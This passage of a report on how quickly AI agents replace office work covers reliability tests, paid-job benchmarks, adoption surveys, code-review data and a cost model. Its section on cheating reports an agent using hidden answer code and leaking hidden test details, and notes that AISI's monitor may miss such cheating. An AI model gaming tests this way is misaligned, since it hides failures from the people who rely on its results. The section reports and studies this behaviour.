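If each answer had an independent 3 percent chance of being wrong, a model would get all 16 right only about 61 percent of the time. The best models did better because their mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, a weakness an employer could discover by testing an agent before relying on it. The rest came from questions that a model got right on only some tries.

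Success on one question was also a poor predictor of success on its variants. When a group of four questions caused the 12 best models any trouble, usually only one of the four was responsible. An agent that files one supplier's invoice correctly may therefore misread a very similar one from another supplier.

These error rates are higher than an office should expect for equally simple work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong. The models also had no tools, such as a program to count letters. About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, a problem that matters less for an agent that works mainly with text.

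The test is also one of the few that measured human errors on the same material. Four people answered one question from each group, using only pen and paper or a blank notepad, and were right 90.8 percent of the time, so the best models made fewer mistakes than people on a single try. People might have done even worse on a fairer sample, because Kelly and colleagues dropped every question that fewer than three of the four could answer. But each person answered a question only once, so the study doesn't show how consistent people are.

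People and models also made different mistakes. People did best on pictures and worst on arithmetic and logic, while models did the reverse. An office's checks are designed to catch human mistakes, such as a sum that doesn't add up, so an agent could make fewer mistakes than the clerk it replaces and still have more of them go undetected.

### Cheating and hidden failure

Some failures look like successes. METR counts an agent as cheating if it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol found hidden code that contained the expected answer. An office agent asked to reconcile two accounts could similarly add a false entry to cover the difference.

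In another case, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests used to score its work. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR believes the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so a rate measured in a test may not carry over to ordinary work.

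Cheating is also hard to count. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to review everything an agent did and mark any cheating. AISI warns that this monitor may miss some cases, so the true rates could be higher than reported.

Honest mistakes can be just as hard to see. In Kelly and colleagues' test, models declined to give a definite answer in only 4 percent of the cases they got wrong. Anthropic's models expressed some doubt in 39 percent of their failures, Google's in 14 percent and OpenAI's in 7 percent. The researchers did not record how often models expressed doubt when they were right, so it is unclear whether doubt is a useful warning.

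Hidden failures cost more than reported ones, so an agent that fails more often can still be cheaper to use if it reports its failures. In a made-up example, redoing a task by hand costs $60, checking it costs $10, and a mistake that nobody notices costs $1,000. If an agent fails at 10 percent of its tasks but always reports it, its failures cost an average of $6 per task. If another agent fails at only 2 percent but never reports it, its failures cost $20 per task if nobody checks the work, or $11.20 if someone checks all of it and redoes the bad tasks.

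With these prices, an employer can stop checking once hidden failures fall below about 1 percent of tasks. In general, the limit is

*C* / (*H* − *R*),

where *C* is the cost of checking a task, *H* the cost of a hidden failure and *R* the cost of redoing the task. This is one way to calculate the reliability threshold, and it depends on the hidden failure rate, which most tests don't report. The formula assumes that the person checking catches every mistake. If some would slip through anyway, checking is worth less and the employer can stop sooner.

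### Tests on whole paid jobs

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on complete projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Its 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, or an average of about 25 hours and $600 each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human graders compare the agent's work with a paid professional's. A project counts as automated only if the agent's version is at least as good, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

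The best agent's score rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026 (Import AI, 2026). The improvement was rapid, but a client who gave all these projects to the best agent in July would have received work below the professional's standard about five times out of six.

Models score much higher on GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from many occupations. In the original results, the best model matched or beat the human expert on just under half of the tasks, and in a later update that rose to about 74 percent. The graders are experts in the same field, and according to Epoch AI, they do not know which version came from the model.

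The two tests use similar grading rules, so most of the difference in results probably comes from the kind of work tested. GDPval tasks mainly produce documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The freelance projects take a person more than three times as long on average, and many involve 3D models, drawings or video. Bookkeeping is more like the GDPval tasks, so agents can probably do more than 16 percent of it.

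Neither score measures how reliable an agent is at a particular job. An agent could reach 74 percent by doing every task perfectly in three quarters of the occupations and doing badly in the rest, or by failing a quarter of the tasks in every occupation. In the first case, an employer could quickly replace people in the occupations the agent does perfectly, but in the second, the employer would have to check all of the agent's work.

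Newer rankings based on GDPval are even weaker evidence about replacing workers, because they compare models with one another and not with people. Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a nine-point lead means that Claude's work would win about 51 percent of direct comparisons with Muse's.

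### What the tests leave out

In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar test. They expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and need little outside information, so even a very high score would not mean that agents could take over a whole profession.

METR similarly warns that the people whose times it uses for its tasks know no more about the project than a new employee or an outside contractor would. An experienced employee who already knows the project would be faster, and can do things that no written instructions cover. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

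The November update included a few tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that none of the designs were useful to them. Models are improving here too. Faisal notes that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. With so few tasks of this kind, it is hard to predict how fast models will improve at them.

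Figures from AI companies suggest that the gap between tests and daily work is large. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of the research tasks from its staff that would take a person two to four hours. By comparison, if an agent's 50 percent horizon were a 40-hour work week, the curve with a *k* of 0.6 would predict success at about 86 percent of three-hour tasks. Success also varies widely between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on the training of new models but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs them.

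Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a similar comparison at 80 percent success. Using the companies' internal data, Naam put the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. These ratios are rough, because the estimates extend METR's chart using models' scores on other tests, and the companies may not define success as METR does. Staff may also give agents harder or vaguer tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. But employers also assign vague tasks, so the companies' figures are probably the better guide to how well an agent would perform in an office.

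Most of these tests also fix the instructions at the start. In an office, a manager may change the payment terms halfway through the month, or two managers may want different things. A good bookkeeper notices the conflict and asks which instruction to follow. An agent can score well on such a test without ever having to do this.

Test scores also don't settle who is liable for mistakes. A client may want a named accountant to sign the accounts and answer for any errors, even if an agent makes fewer. An accounting firm might then keep the accountant to sign, even if the agent's test results improved.

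## Evidence from workplaces that already use AI agents

Surveys, company records and payroll data come closer than test scores to showing whether employers have given agents any work and whether those employers now need fewer people. Most of this evidence covers all kinds of AI together, because statistical agencies have rarely counted agents separately.

### Access, use and handing over work

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share using AI at 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and early May 2026. By early October it was 24.6 percent, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Census figures by the consultancy Kent Applied. Large firms use AI more. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and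 “Super Intelligence”* that the share averaged 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees over the six surveys up to early October.

The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so these figures can't be treated as one series with the older ones, which began below 4 percent in 2023. In October 2026 an executive order required the Bureau to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the question. The first two surveys with the new wording gave 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the change doesn't seem to have confused respondents badly.

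Other countries report higher figures, partly because their surveys use different questions and cover different firms. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, found that 35 percent of firms with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12 percent in late 2023. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that the share rose 17 percentage points in one year.

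The share of American firms using AI rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, while the share of farms with a tractor took about seven years to rise as much. But a farmer had to buy a tractor to be counted, whereas a firm can count as an AI user because someone drafted a letter with a chatbot. The share of firms using AI therefore probably overstates how much of the work AI does, while the share of farms with a tractor in 1930 understated how much of the work tractors did.

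Surveys that ask about access, regular use and whole tasks give very different numbers:

| What the survey counts | Share (%) | Place and date |
|---|---|---|
| Workers whose firm uses AI | 78 | US, November 2025 |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41 | US, November 2025 |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 35 | US, November 2025 |
| Workers who used it for their job daily in the past week | 12 | US, November 2025 |
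| Workers who use AI at least weekly | 44 | Euro area, 2026 |
| Workers who use AI daily | 18 | Euro area, 2026 |
| AI-using firms that use it extensively | 10 | UK, June 2026 |
| AI-using firms that use AI agents | 7 | UK, 2025 |

The American figures come from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys. Allen treats the 78 percent as an upper bound on access, since a person can work at a firm that uses AI without using it themselves. The euro area figures come from a European Central Bank survey reported in Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026). Even regular use can be light. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

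The last row, from the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, is the closest these official figures come to counting agents. In that research, 16 percent of businesses used AI at all, so only about 1 percent of all businesses used agents. The research predates the agents of 2026, and the share must be higher now.

By early 2026 many American firms had AI, but few had handed over much of their work to it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) examined what AI does to a firm's tasks, using answers that about 117,000 American businesses gave the Census Bureau between November 2025 and February 2026. Two thirds of the firms using AI said they used it only to help people with their tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small number. Only about one business in ten responded to the survey, and firms with something to say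 about AI may have been more likely to answer.

### Twice as many code changes

Software companies have gone furthest in giving agents a large part of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for developers to double their *pull requests* within a year. Pull requests are sets of code changes submitted for review before they become part of the product. The company paid for AI tools and put no limit on anyone's use of them. The study's data cover 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

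The company hit its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labeled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't simply splitting the same work into more pieces.

To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use the tools, relative to coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is a 46 percent increase, mostly from continued use rather than the initial switch. Two other methods gave only 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero at the usual standard. The wide range is hard to avoid because output rose across the company in early 2026, and almost everyone was using AI by then.

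Starting to use AI also raised output more in newer code. The increase was about 44 percent in code collections created since 2022 and 12 percent in older ones, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. Electric motors had similarly done more for new factories than for old ones. But the newer code also uses more modern programming languages, and the study can't separate the effect of age from the effect of language.

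There is no evidence that the company needed fewer developers. Its total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while output per developer doubled, which implies that about 50% more people were contributing code. Some of the added contributors may have been managers, whose output rose most after they started using AI.

### Who checks the extra work

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests to review but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. It coped mainly by having software do more of the checking. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviews also became less detailed, and the share of pull requests on which a person commented fell from 39 to 21 percent.

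The total number of changes had grown so much that people were still reviewing about 2.4 times as many as before, so the agents had not freed up the senior developers.

However, the company now acted as if agents had passed the reliability threshold for nearly a third of its code changes. This may have been a good decision, since the share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat. But that measure is coarse and would miss working code that will be hard to repair later.

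Some programmers outside companies have gone further. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They found that most AI-generated pull requests received no review. When there was a review, it usually came from another AI agent. This is more worrying for a bank's software, which needs a second reader, than for a hobbyist's program.

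### Why releases grew much less

A pull request is useful to customers only once it is part of a working product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) therefore follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026 and measures their output at several stages. It matches each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tools: those that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until the task is done.

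| Stage | Output after adopting all three kinds of tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 percent, while releases rose by 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate a low *elasticity of substitution* between the two, 0.25, which means that more of one does very little to make up for a shortage of the other.

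Suppose that code and human effort count equally at some stage and both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the formula for the output *Y* from an amount of code *X* is

*Y* = (0.5 × *X*⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3)

if human effort stays the same. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. Multiplying it by 2.8 raises output by 24 percent, and no amount of code could raise it by more than 26 percent. After the first doubling, a better coding agent is almost worthless at this stage unless people also review faster or an agent takes over the review.

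The change at He and colleagues' company matters because, if AI tools can review code well enough, the limit moves to a later stage, perhaps to deciding what to build. Agents could also take on tasks they don't do now, so the elasticity could be quite different in two years.

Developers don't control the last stage, which is whether people use the software. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps did not rise. Either the extra apps were poor or users had no time for them, and an agent can't fix the second problem by writing more software.

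The 30 percent figure may miss some improvements, because Demirer and colleagues could measure quality only indirectly and a count of releases doesn't show whether each one now contains more. Quartz (2026) points out that code written today may reach users weeks or months later, and that agents working alone became widely available only in mid-2025. Some of the gap could therefore be temporary, like the early dip in the J-curve. Demirer and colleagues also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where a firm would be most likely to respond to faster programming by cutting its payroll.

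### What firms report about jobs

Few firms say that AI has changed how many people they employ. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026), an economist's summary of the Census answers, reports that 2.0 percent of businesses said AI had reduced their employment in the previous six months, 2.3 percent said it had increased it, and 95.7 percent reported no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier. These percentages seem to cover only firms that use AI, because more than 5 percent reported a change in the earlier round, when only about 5 percent of all firms used it.

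British firms lean more toward cuts than American ones. ONS found that 6 percent of firms using AI to improve their operations had cut staff because of AI, and 1 percent had added staff. The British survey is several months later, and the American one includes many tiny firms. A business with four employees can't cut its staff by 5 percent, so a count of firms may miss changes at the few large ones where most people work.

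*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms that used AI in more of their functions and invested more in it were more likely to report job cuts, while firms where employees only used it for their own tasks were no more likely to report them. We would expect this if cutting jobs requires complementary investment, but a firm planning cuts might also invest in AI to make them possible.

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives and found that nine in ten had seen no effect of AI on employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, or seven jobs in a firm of 1,000 people. They may be poor forecasters of AI, since they use it for only 1.5 hours a week, but their expectations still matter because they decide whom to hire.

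### Young workers and people never hired

Managers asked about job cuts may overlook vacancies they never advertised, but payroll records can capture the resulting drop in employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses data from ADP, which handles pay for millions of Americans, to compare occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as programming and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and pay hardly changed.

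Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found that chatbots had close to zero effect on workers' earnings and hours in Denmark. In 2023 and 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved their users about 3 percent of their working time, but the data ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 1 percent.

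The two results conflict less than they seem to. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8 percent of an occupation, a 13 percent fall in their number reduces its total employment by about 1 percent, which an average over all ages could easily miss. The Danish comparison also mainly follows people who already had jobs, so it is poorly suited to detecting people who were never hired. Both studies end before agents could do much office work. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of such evidence, aleximas considers it too early for the data to show the effects of agents like Claude Code.

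A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered under the title *1m+ missing jobs*, estimates that white-collar employment in the United States is 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. The report attributes the gap more to a lack of hiring than to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

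### Other reasons firms stopped hiring

The timing is evidence against AI as the main cause. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and no AI system could take over a junior analyst's job. The Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since March 2022, and higher rates make firms that depend on borrowing or on patient investors cautious about hiring. Many technology companies had also hired far too many people in 2021. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations was changing only a little faster than in the early years of the internet, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

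Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen partly address this by removing changes that affected a whole firm, so a company that stopped hiring altogether because of interest rates would not produce their result. But a company short of money may well cut back on junior programmers before junior salespeople, whether or not it uses AI, and their method wouldn't remove that difference.

Overhiring is a weaker explanation for the Burning Glass figures. If firms had too many people in April 2023, they would shrink only until they were back on the old trend, but they are now 1.5 million jobs below it. That trend extrapolates from the years before 2020, however, and white-collar employment might have slowed anyway. Interest rates are harder to dismiss as an explanation, although the Federal Reserve began cutting them in September 2024 and the jobs had not come back two years later.

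Companies' explanations for their layoffs are weak evidence of whether AI caused them. Allen notes that senior leaders may now feel pressure to present AI as a way of making their firms efficient. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2021 has a reason to blame AI for letting them go, since that makes the layoffs look like foresight. Companies may also understate AI's role, because a firm that is replacing people with AI may prefer not to tell the staff it still needs.

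AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in a few occupations, most likely in programming. There is little evidence that it accounts for most of the missing white-collar jobs.

### Hiring and horse breeding

If employers have cut back on hiring because they expect AI to do the work, total employment understates the change. The number of horses was misleading in the same way in the 1920s, when breeding had collapsed but old horses still did most of the pulling. Suppose 5 percent of an occupation's workers leave each year and employers replace only half of them. After five years the number of openings has halved, but employment is down by just 12 percent, and a survey of job cuts would find none because nobody has lost a job.

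Hiring graduates differs from breeding horses in two ways that weaken the comparison. A colt took about three years to become a working horse, so a breeder had to guess what horses would be worth by then. An employer who skips a year of hiring can start again the next month, so a fall in hiring is a much weaker sign of long-run expectations than a fall in breeding was. Less breeding also meant fewer horses later, but graduates who aren't hired still need work. They may accept lower pay, in the same occupation or another, which makes keeping people more attractive.

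Employers may also come to regret hiring fewer juniors, because a firm that still needs experienced accountants in 2036 will usually have to find them among the juniors of 2026. Farmers didn't have this problem because they were giving up horses and didn't need young ones to replace the old.

### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a firm that replaced people with AI and then partly reversed that decision. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. The assistant resolved customers' problems in under two minutes, compared with 11 before.

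In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept its AI assistant, though news sites described the experiment as a failure. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 human agents and had saved $60 million.

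These are Klarna's own figures, and it was selling stock to the public that year. The share of chats an assistant handles is also a poor measure of the share of work it does. If an easy question takes a person 3 minutes and a hard one 12, an assistant that handles all the easy ones can take two thirds of the chats and still save only a third of the time. The remaining chats are residual tasks, the ones in which an angry customer most wants to talk to a person. Klarna seems to have found the limit by relying on the assistant too much, which was possible because it could hire people back within weeks. A farmer who had sold his horses too early found it harder to reverse the decision.

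### Waymo and its regulator

Waymo's cars do a driver's whole job with no one at the wheel, though they are not the kind of AI agent used in offices. By November 2026 they were giving more than half a million rides a week. Fortune reported that month that, in Waymo's analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but its cars kept driving in cities.

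This may be reasonable, even though every rider who takes the wheel instead is presumably more likely to crash. The average comes from all the roads Waymo's cars have driven on, and may not reflect the risk on a closed freeway at night. The cars also share their software, so a fault can send car after car into the same closure, whereas one human driver misreading a row of cones doesn't make other drivers more likely to do so. A regulator who sees several cars make the same strange mistake has reason to fear a rare disaster that has not yet happened in 270 million miles of driving.

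The sanction is also different. Waymo's whole fleet shares one license, so there is no way to suspend a single car's license as the police can a bad driver's.

An employer that uses an AI agent for its accounts runs the same risk. If a tax authority or the agent's developer suspends the agent after a few odd errors elsewhere, every firm that relies on it loses its bookkeeping on the same day. Waymo's passengers could take the slower streets or call a driver, but a firm that has let all its bookkeepers go may have no such alternative. Firms therefore have reason to keep a few bookkeepers even when the agent makes fewer mistakes than they do.

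## A worked model of the delay between cost parity and replacement

A firm can have several reasons to keep a person on a task that an AI agent could do for less, and a small model lets us compare those reasons. The numbers in the model are illustrative, except those credited to a named study.

### The full cost of one task

Suppose it costs a firm $50 to have a person settle a disputed invoice, including the cost of that person's occasional mistakes. An agent can attempt the same task for $2. A person then checks the result and redoes the task by hand if it isn't good enough. The agent's expected full cost per task is

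*A* = *r* + *c* + *q* × *h* + (1 − *q*) × *e* × *L* + *u*.

Here *r* is the cost of running the agent, *c* the cost of checking its work, *q* the share of its work that the checker rejects, and *h* the cost of a person doing the task. A share *e* of the accepted work is wrong, each such error causes a loss of *L*, and *u* is upkeep.

| Part of the cost (illustrative) | Calculation | Cost per task |
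|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | | $2 |
| Checking | | $10 |
| Redoing rejected work | 20% × $50 | $10 |
| Errors in accepted work | 80% × 2% × $500 | $8 |
| Upkeep | | $5 |
| Total | | $35 |

Measured by running cost alone, the agent is 25 times cheaper than the person. Measured by full cost, it is about 1.4 times cheaper.

If each missed error costs $2,000 instead of $500, the total rises to $59 and the person is cheaper. The two cost the same when the loss is about $1,440. An agent with the same success rate can therefore be worth buying for one office but not for another. With a $2,000 loss, halving the number of missed errors would reduce the agent's cost to $43, while it would cost $57 if the checker never had to reject anything.

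GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, allows a similar calculation with measured times. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an expert takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a version of it. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes to do the task, and graders prefer its work to the expert's 39 percent of the time. If the expert reviews one draft and redoes the task whenever the draft isn't better, the average task takes 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. Even with a perfect and instant model, the process could be at most 3.7 times as fast, because the review would still take 109 minutes. That limit may be too low, since graders spent the 109 minutes comparing versions and an office might check a single draft faster. The expert could also accept a draft that is good enough.

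### Which improvements matter most

Starting from the $35 base case, these changes have very different effects:

| Change (illustrative) | Full cost per task | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost falls from $2 to $0.20 | $33.20 | $1.80 |
| Rejected work falls from 20% to 10% | $31.00 | $4.00 |
| Errors in accepted work fall from 2% to 1% | $31.00 | $4.00 |
| Checking cost falls from $10 to $5 | $30.00 | $5.00 |
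| The last three changes together | $21.50 | $13.50 |

A tenfold fall in the price of running the agent saves less than half as much as any of the other changes. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this difference between running and checking costs. They expect the cost of automating work to keep falling quickly, while checking can get only so cheap because it takes human time. They also warn against using AI to check AI, because both may miss the same errors. In the formula, a cheap AI checker lowers *c* but could raise *e*. If it cut the checking cost from $10 to $1 but let the share of wrong accepted work rise from 2 to 5 percent, the full cost would rise by $3.

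Letting the agent retry rejected work also saves money. If each attempt has an independent 80 percent chance of passing the check, an accepted version takes 1.25 attempts on average and costs $15 to run and check, compared with $22 if a person redoes the rejected work. Retrying lowers the full cost to $30, after allowing for slightly more missed errors. But in the reliability tests, agents failed some tasks every time, and on such tasks each further attempt wastes $12.

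The formula also assumes that people check as carefully as their employer would like. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses similar costs but lets the worker decide how much to check. In the base case, an employee who skips the check saves $20 worth of work per task, $10 on checking and $10 on redoing. The employer's full cost then rises from $35 to $115, because all the bad work gets through. The employee is better off skipping the check if each error causes them less than $100 worth of trouble. So even cheap agents can be expensive for a firm whose staff have little to lose from mistakes.

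### Recovering the cost of integration

Before the firm can use the agent, it has to connect the agent to its records and reorganize the work. Suppose this costs $600,000 once. If the agent saves $15 per task, a firm with 10,000 tasks a year needs four years to recover the money, and a firm with 100,000 tasks a year needs less than five months.

The small firm may do even better by waiting. If integration will cost 40 percent less next year, waiting saves $240,000. The small firm gives up $150,000 in savings during that year, so it comes out $90,000 ahead. The large firm would give up $1.5 million to save the same $240,000, so it should go ahead now. Ignoring interest, a firm gains by waiting a year if it expects the integration cost to fall by more than a year's savings. If the cost fell by another 40 percent the year after, waiting again would save the small firm only $144,000, less than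 the $150,000 it would give up, so it would wait one year. A firm with 5,000 tasks would wait three years if the cost kept falling at that rate.

Uncertainty about the cost of integration makes waiting more attractive. Suppose the small firm will need this work done for only four more years. If integration is certain to cost $360,000 next year, waiting is worth $90,000. If it is equally likely to cost $200,000 or $520,000, waiting is worth $125,000 on average, because the firm can choose not to integrate if the cost turns out to be $520,000.

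Better agents can also be a reason to wait, if a system installed today can't make full use of them. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a theoretical paper from the investment firm Omega Venture Partners, measures this by the share of future progress that an existing installation captures. Suppose today's agents save $15 per task and next year's will save $25, but a firm that installs now will capture only a fifth of the $10 improvement. Over four years, it saves $15 in the first year and $17 in each of the next three, or $66 for each task it does per year. If it waits a year, it saves $25 in each of the last three years, or $75. A firm that does more than 40,000 tasks a year should install now and pay for integration again next year, because the first year's savings cover the extra cost.

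If a firm that installs now can still capture more than half of the improvement, installing now is better than waiting. Tewari therefore recommends modular systems, which let a firm replace the model without rebuilding everything around it. A firm can also run a small trial, which is better than waiting only if what the staff learn is worth more than the trial costs.

A shared service removes most of these reasons to wait. Suppose a vendor does the integration once and charges each customer $20,000 to connect and $5 per task. The small firm saves $10 per task, or $100,000 a year, and recovers its connection cost in less than three months. Waiting could save it at most $20,000. The vendor recovers its $600,000 once customers have run 120,000 tasks, which takes twelve small firms one year. The large firm would pay $500,000 a year in fees, so building its own system would be cheaper after about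 14 months. This all assumes that the firms' records and rules are similar enough for one integration to serve them all.

### When someone has to stay

The firm benefits from the $15 saving only if it pays for less labor or has other useful work for its current staff. An agent that does 77 percent of a bookkeeper's job saves no salary if the office has only one bookkeeper and someone must still do the other 23 percent.

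A team of ten can shrink, but by less than 77 percent. In the base case, checking and redoing take up $20 of the original $50, so people still do 40 percent of the work on the tasks the agent covers. Together with the uncovered tasks, that leaves enough work for 5.4 people, so the firm needs six:

| Share of the job the agent covers (%) | People needed, office of one | People needed, team of ten | Team of ten if nobody has to check or redo |
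|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 77 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 90 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

(These illustrative figures assume that the remaining work is spread evenly over the year. If eight people are needed at the end of each month, the team stays at eight, just as a corn farmer kept enough horses for the weeding season.)

Some offices with one bookkeeper could get around the problem by splitting the job. An office could let its bookkeeper go if an outside accountant would do the remaining 23 percent of the work, and the checking, for half the bookkeeper's salary. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how much it costs to split the job in this way. If the split costs little, AI narrows the job and can reduce employment, unless lower prices attract enough new customers. If the tasks can't be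 separated, AI helps the worker but doesn't replace them.

The remaining tasks may also become more valuable. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that a worker freed from some tasks can concentrate on the ones that limit the quality of the whole product. Workers' income can then rise even as machines take over part of their work. A bookkeeper who no longer enters invoices might collect unpaid bills instead, which could be worth more to the firm than the salary it would save by cutting the job.

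Replacement can lag behind installation too. If the firm avoids layoffs and one of the ten leaves each year, it takes four years to get from ten people to six.

### From one firm to an adoption curve

To extend the model from single firms to a whole market, suppose the typical firm has 2,500 of these tasks a year and about two thirds of firms have between 500 and 12,500. Firms install an agent only if they expect to recover the integration cost within two years, because they can't predict further ahead. At first, integration costs $600,000 and the agent saves $15 per task, so a firm needs at least 20,000 tasks a year. The integration cost then falls by 20 percent a year, while the saving per task stays the same.

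| Years after the base case | Adoption threshold (tasks a year) | Firms using the agent (%) | Share of all tasks in those firms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 10 | 62 |
| 5 | 6,600 | 27 | 84 |
| 10 | 2,100 | 54 | 96 |
| 15 | 700 | 78 | 99 |
| 20 | 230 | 93 | over 99 |

The 10-90 lag is 18.5 years when we count firms, but the first tenth of firms to adopt already accounts for 62 percent of the work. Li and colleagues find an even more extreme case in computer vision. More than 99.99 percent of firms would automate nothing with systems of their own, but the few remaining firms are so large that about a tenth of the labor would be worth automating. A survey of firms could therefore show slow adoption while most of the work was being automated.

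The model also gives the delay between cost parity and adoption. Suppose the running cost had halved every year before the base case while the other costs stayed the same. The running cost would have matched the person's $50 about 4.6 years before the base case, and the full cost would have matched it about 1.6 years later. But the typical firm, with 2,500 tasks, does not install the agent until 9.3 years after the base case, when the threshold has fallen to 2,500. The total delay from running-cost parity to installation is about 14 years, nearly all of it due to the integration cost. If that cost fell by 40 percent a year instead of 20, the delay would be about nine years.

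Even 14 years somewhat underestimates the delay for a firm of this size. Its 2,500 tasks are the work of two people, who cost $62,500 a year each. With the agent, the firm has work for 0.8 of a person but must employ one, so it saves $25,000 a year instead of the $37,500 the formula predicts.

### What could make the change sudden

Most improvements shift the curve only a little. The next table changes one thing at a time at the start, before the integration cost begins to fall:

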